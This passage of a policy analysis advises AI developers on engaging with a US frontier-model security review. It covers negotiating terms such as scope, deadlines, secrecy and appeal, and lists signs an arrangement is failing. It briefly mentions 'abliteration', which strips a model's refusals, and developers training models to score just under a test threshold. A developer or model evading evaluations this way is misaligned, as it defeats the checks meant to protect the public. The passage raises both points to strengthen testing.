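A market leader with government contracts usually has the strongest reasons to engage early, because its models are the most likely to worry officials and it has other business to protect. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden warn that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources or becoming trusted partners.

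But a department that is both customer and tester may use what it learns in one role against the company in the other. In its memo on Anthropic, the Pentagon held some of the company's questions against it, which suggests the risk is real. A market leader should keep testing separate from sales and ask that procurement officials not see its test results. It can also accept a request but object to it publicly, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, so that officials can't easily present its consent as approval of the process.

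A smaller rival probably has much less to gain from engaging early. Axios' sources expected the US framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. If a company faces only a 3 percent chance of a 40-day intervention, its expected delay is 1.2 days, and almost any review would take longer.

The fixed costs are also a greater burden for a small company. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider what security clearances their staff would need for classified evaluations. Ten cleared employees would be 5 percent of a company of 200, but 0.2 percent of a company of 5,000.

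Such a company can reasonably put off government testing and work on getting fair rules. It could support ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which more than 25 organisations backed, according to Stan. The company should still test its own models for cyber capabilities, because its next one may be much stronger. It can ask officials about that model during training, before it has a launch date to meet.

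A developer that publishes its model's weights (an open-weight developer) has little legal reason to join the US framework, since the framework reportedly does not restrict open models after release. But it has a particularly good safety reason to test before release, because it cannot recall copies of the model or force users to install a fix.

Testers should also examine what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies called for attention to this risk, including "abliteration", which alters a model so that it stops refusing requests. They also wanted to preserve the benefits of open weights for research and safety. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, both closely associated with open models, were among the signatories on 9 November.

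Open-weight developers might also benefit from a statute. The framework is unpublished, so officials could change these developers' exemption without notice. The safeguards that the Center for American Progress wants from Congress would also cover restrictions on open-weight models.

Ropes & Gray warned that a company based outside the United States may raise concerns at home about data sovereignty and national security if it submits a model to an American signals intelligence agency. Such a company will usually do better to start with its own government's testers, or with the EU's published code if it sells in the EU. If it needs American customers or computing power, it could approach CAISI, a civilian body, before the NSA.

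The Paris Declaration may eventually let a company use one set of tests in several countries, because its signatories want evaluation methods and results that countries can compare. But the United States did not sign, so a foreign developer cannot assume that the US government will accept the results.

### Terms worth negotiating

The government would give up little by agreeing to most of the terms below. The limits in the last column are reasonable even from a developer's point of view, because a review that could never inconvenience a developer would not protect anyone.

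| Term | What a developer can ask for | What the government can reasonably refuse, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A named model, a list of the risks officials will test for, and its own results | The test questions and the exact threshold, because a developer could train a model to score just below it |
| Time limits | A fixed end date, after which silence means no objection | Automatic clearance for a model that arrives late or changes substantially, because testers would not have examined the final version properly |
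| Protection of secrets | A list of who sees what, secure storage, a deletion date and a ban on operational use | Secrecy from other agencies in an emergency, because they may need to warn victims |
| Written reasons | A description of any problem that is detailed enough for engineers to reproduce it | Intelligence sources and methods, because disclosure could endanger them |
| Appeal | A quick decision by someone who did not make the first one | Suspension of every restriction during the appeal, because the harm could happen first |
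| Publication and other testers | Freedom to publish general results and to work with foreign governments' testers | Publication of unpatched flaws, because attackers could use them, and foreign access before a short head start for urgent repairs |
| Equal treatment | The same tests and deadlines for rivals with similar models | Identical outcomes, because safeguards and customers differ |
| Expiry | An end date, or an earlier end if a law covers the same subject | An end to secrecy about dangerous flaws, because the danger may outlast the agreement |
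| Exit | A right to leave on 30 days' notice, with deletion of the government's copies | Exit halfway through a worrying review, because a developer could use it to escape a bad result |

A developer that can get only a few of these should probably ask first for written reasons. It can't fix a problem nobody has described to it, and without written reasons it would struggle to argue an appeal or show that officials treated a rival differently.

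Officials could give developers written reasons for their decisions even when some details are secret. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would classify models as security risks and what appeal or remediation process developers would have. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), they requested an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. Officials could use the same format for developers, reserving the annex for staff with security clearances.

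The developer also needs to know which agencies the agreement binds, since Anthropic's agreement with CAISI did not prevent the June order. Officials can reasonably refuse to give up their emergency powers, but they could promise to call a named person at the developer and explain the concern before using those powers, unless even a few hours' delay would be dangerous.

Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* advises developers to establish which materials they will share, who will receive them, and how the government will protect model weights and trade secrets. Ropes & Gray adds that someone might later subpoena the information a company gave the clearinghouse about software flaws. An agency's promise of confidentiality may not prevent that, so a developer should share what defenders need and leave out material that would only help someone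 suing it.

*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on the website of the software vendor Emergent, reports that the White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. If agencies agree, this could encourage candour, but a state attorney general or a private customer could still sue.

Freedom to publish has become more important since the Paris Declaration, whose signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. A US agreement that barred them from publishing any test result could conflict with that promise. Both companies should get a written definition of "sensitive" and a date after which they may publish details of flaws that defenders have fixed.

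They also need a clear rule on foreign testers, because the White House could renew the request about UK AISI that it reportedly dropped in October. Giving American agencies a fixed head start of, say, seven days would let them begin urgent repairs and let developers plan their British tests.

Equal treatment is harder to check, because one developer has no right to see another's file. The Center for American Progress suggested that a president might hold back one company's model while clearing a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The government could make favouritism easier to detect by publishing the number of reviews each year and their median and maximum lengths. If there were only three or four reviews in a year, it might reasonably delay publishing the figures to protect release plans.

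A voluntary agreement's expiry clause needs a date, because a clause that depends only on legislation can last indefinitely. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) had no end date and were to last until regulation replaced them, but Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law. A one-year term would make both sides decide whether the arrangement was worth renewing.

### Signs that an arrangement is failing

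An arrangement can suit a developer well while doing nothing for the public, since an easy review leads to quick releases. The two therefore need different warning signs. A developer should worry if:

- Officials want more than the text provides. In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. Executive Order 14409 provides for early access only to models above a threshold.
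- Officials begin to describe voluntary steps as compulsory. In October the White House task force called incident reporting a national security obligation, although its statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement, as Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reported.
- A review keeps restarting after minor changes to the model.
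- Test results come up in talks about government contracts.
- Officials make important requests by phone and will not confirm them in writing.
- Similar models from rivals get through much faster, and nobody explains why.

For the public, the signs include:

- Outsiders cannot tell who is taking part. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA official did not name the participating companies. In AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim says that if companies were building or testing potentially harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know".
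- Reviews never change anything. If 20 models went through without a single repair or delay, they might all have been safe, but it would be more likely that the tests were weak or that officials were reluctant to act on them.
- Known flaws stay open. A clearinghouse that finds 60 serious flaws and still has 40 unpatched after three months is mainly building a list for thieves.
- Agencies with relevant expertise are missing. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no visible role in the new task force for CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.
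- Officials decide each case without published rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* described this in June as a "shadow AI policy". If nobody outside knows the standard, nobody can tell whether officials relaxed it for a favoured company.

One of these signs alone may have an innocent explanation, especially in a new programme. A developer that sees several does not have to leave at once. It could keep reporting dangerous flaws but withhold models that lack safeguards until officials put the missing terms in writing.
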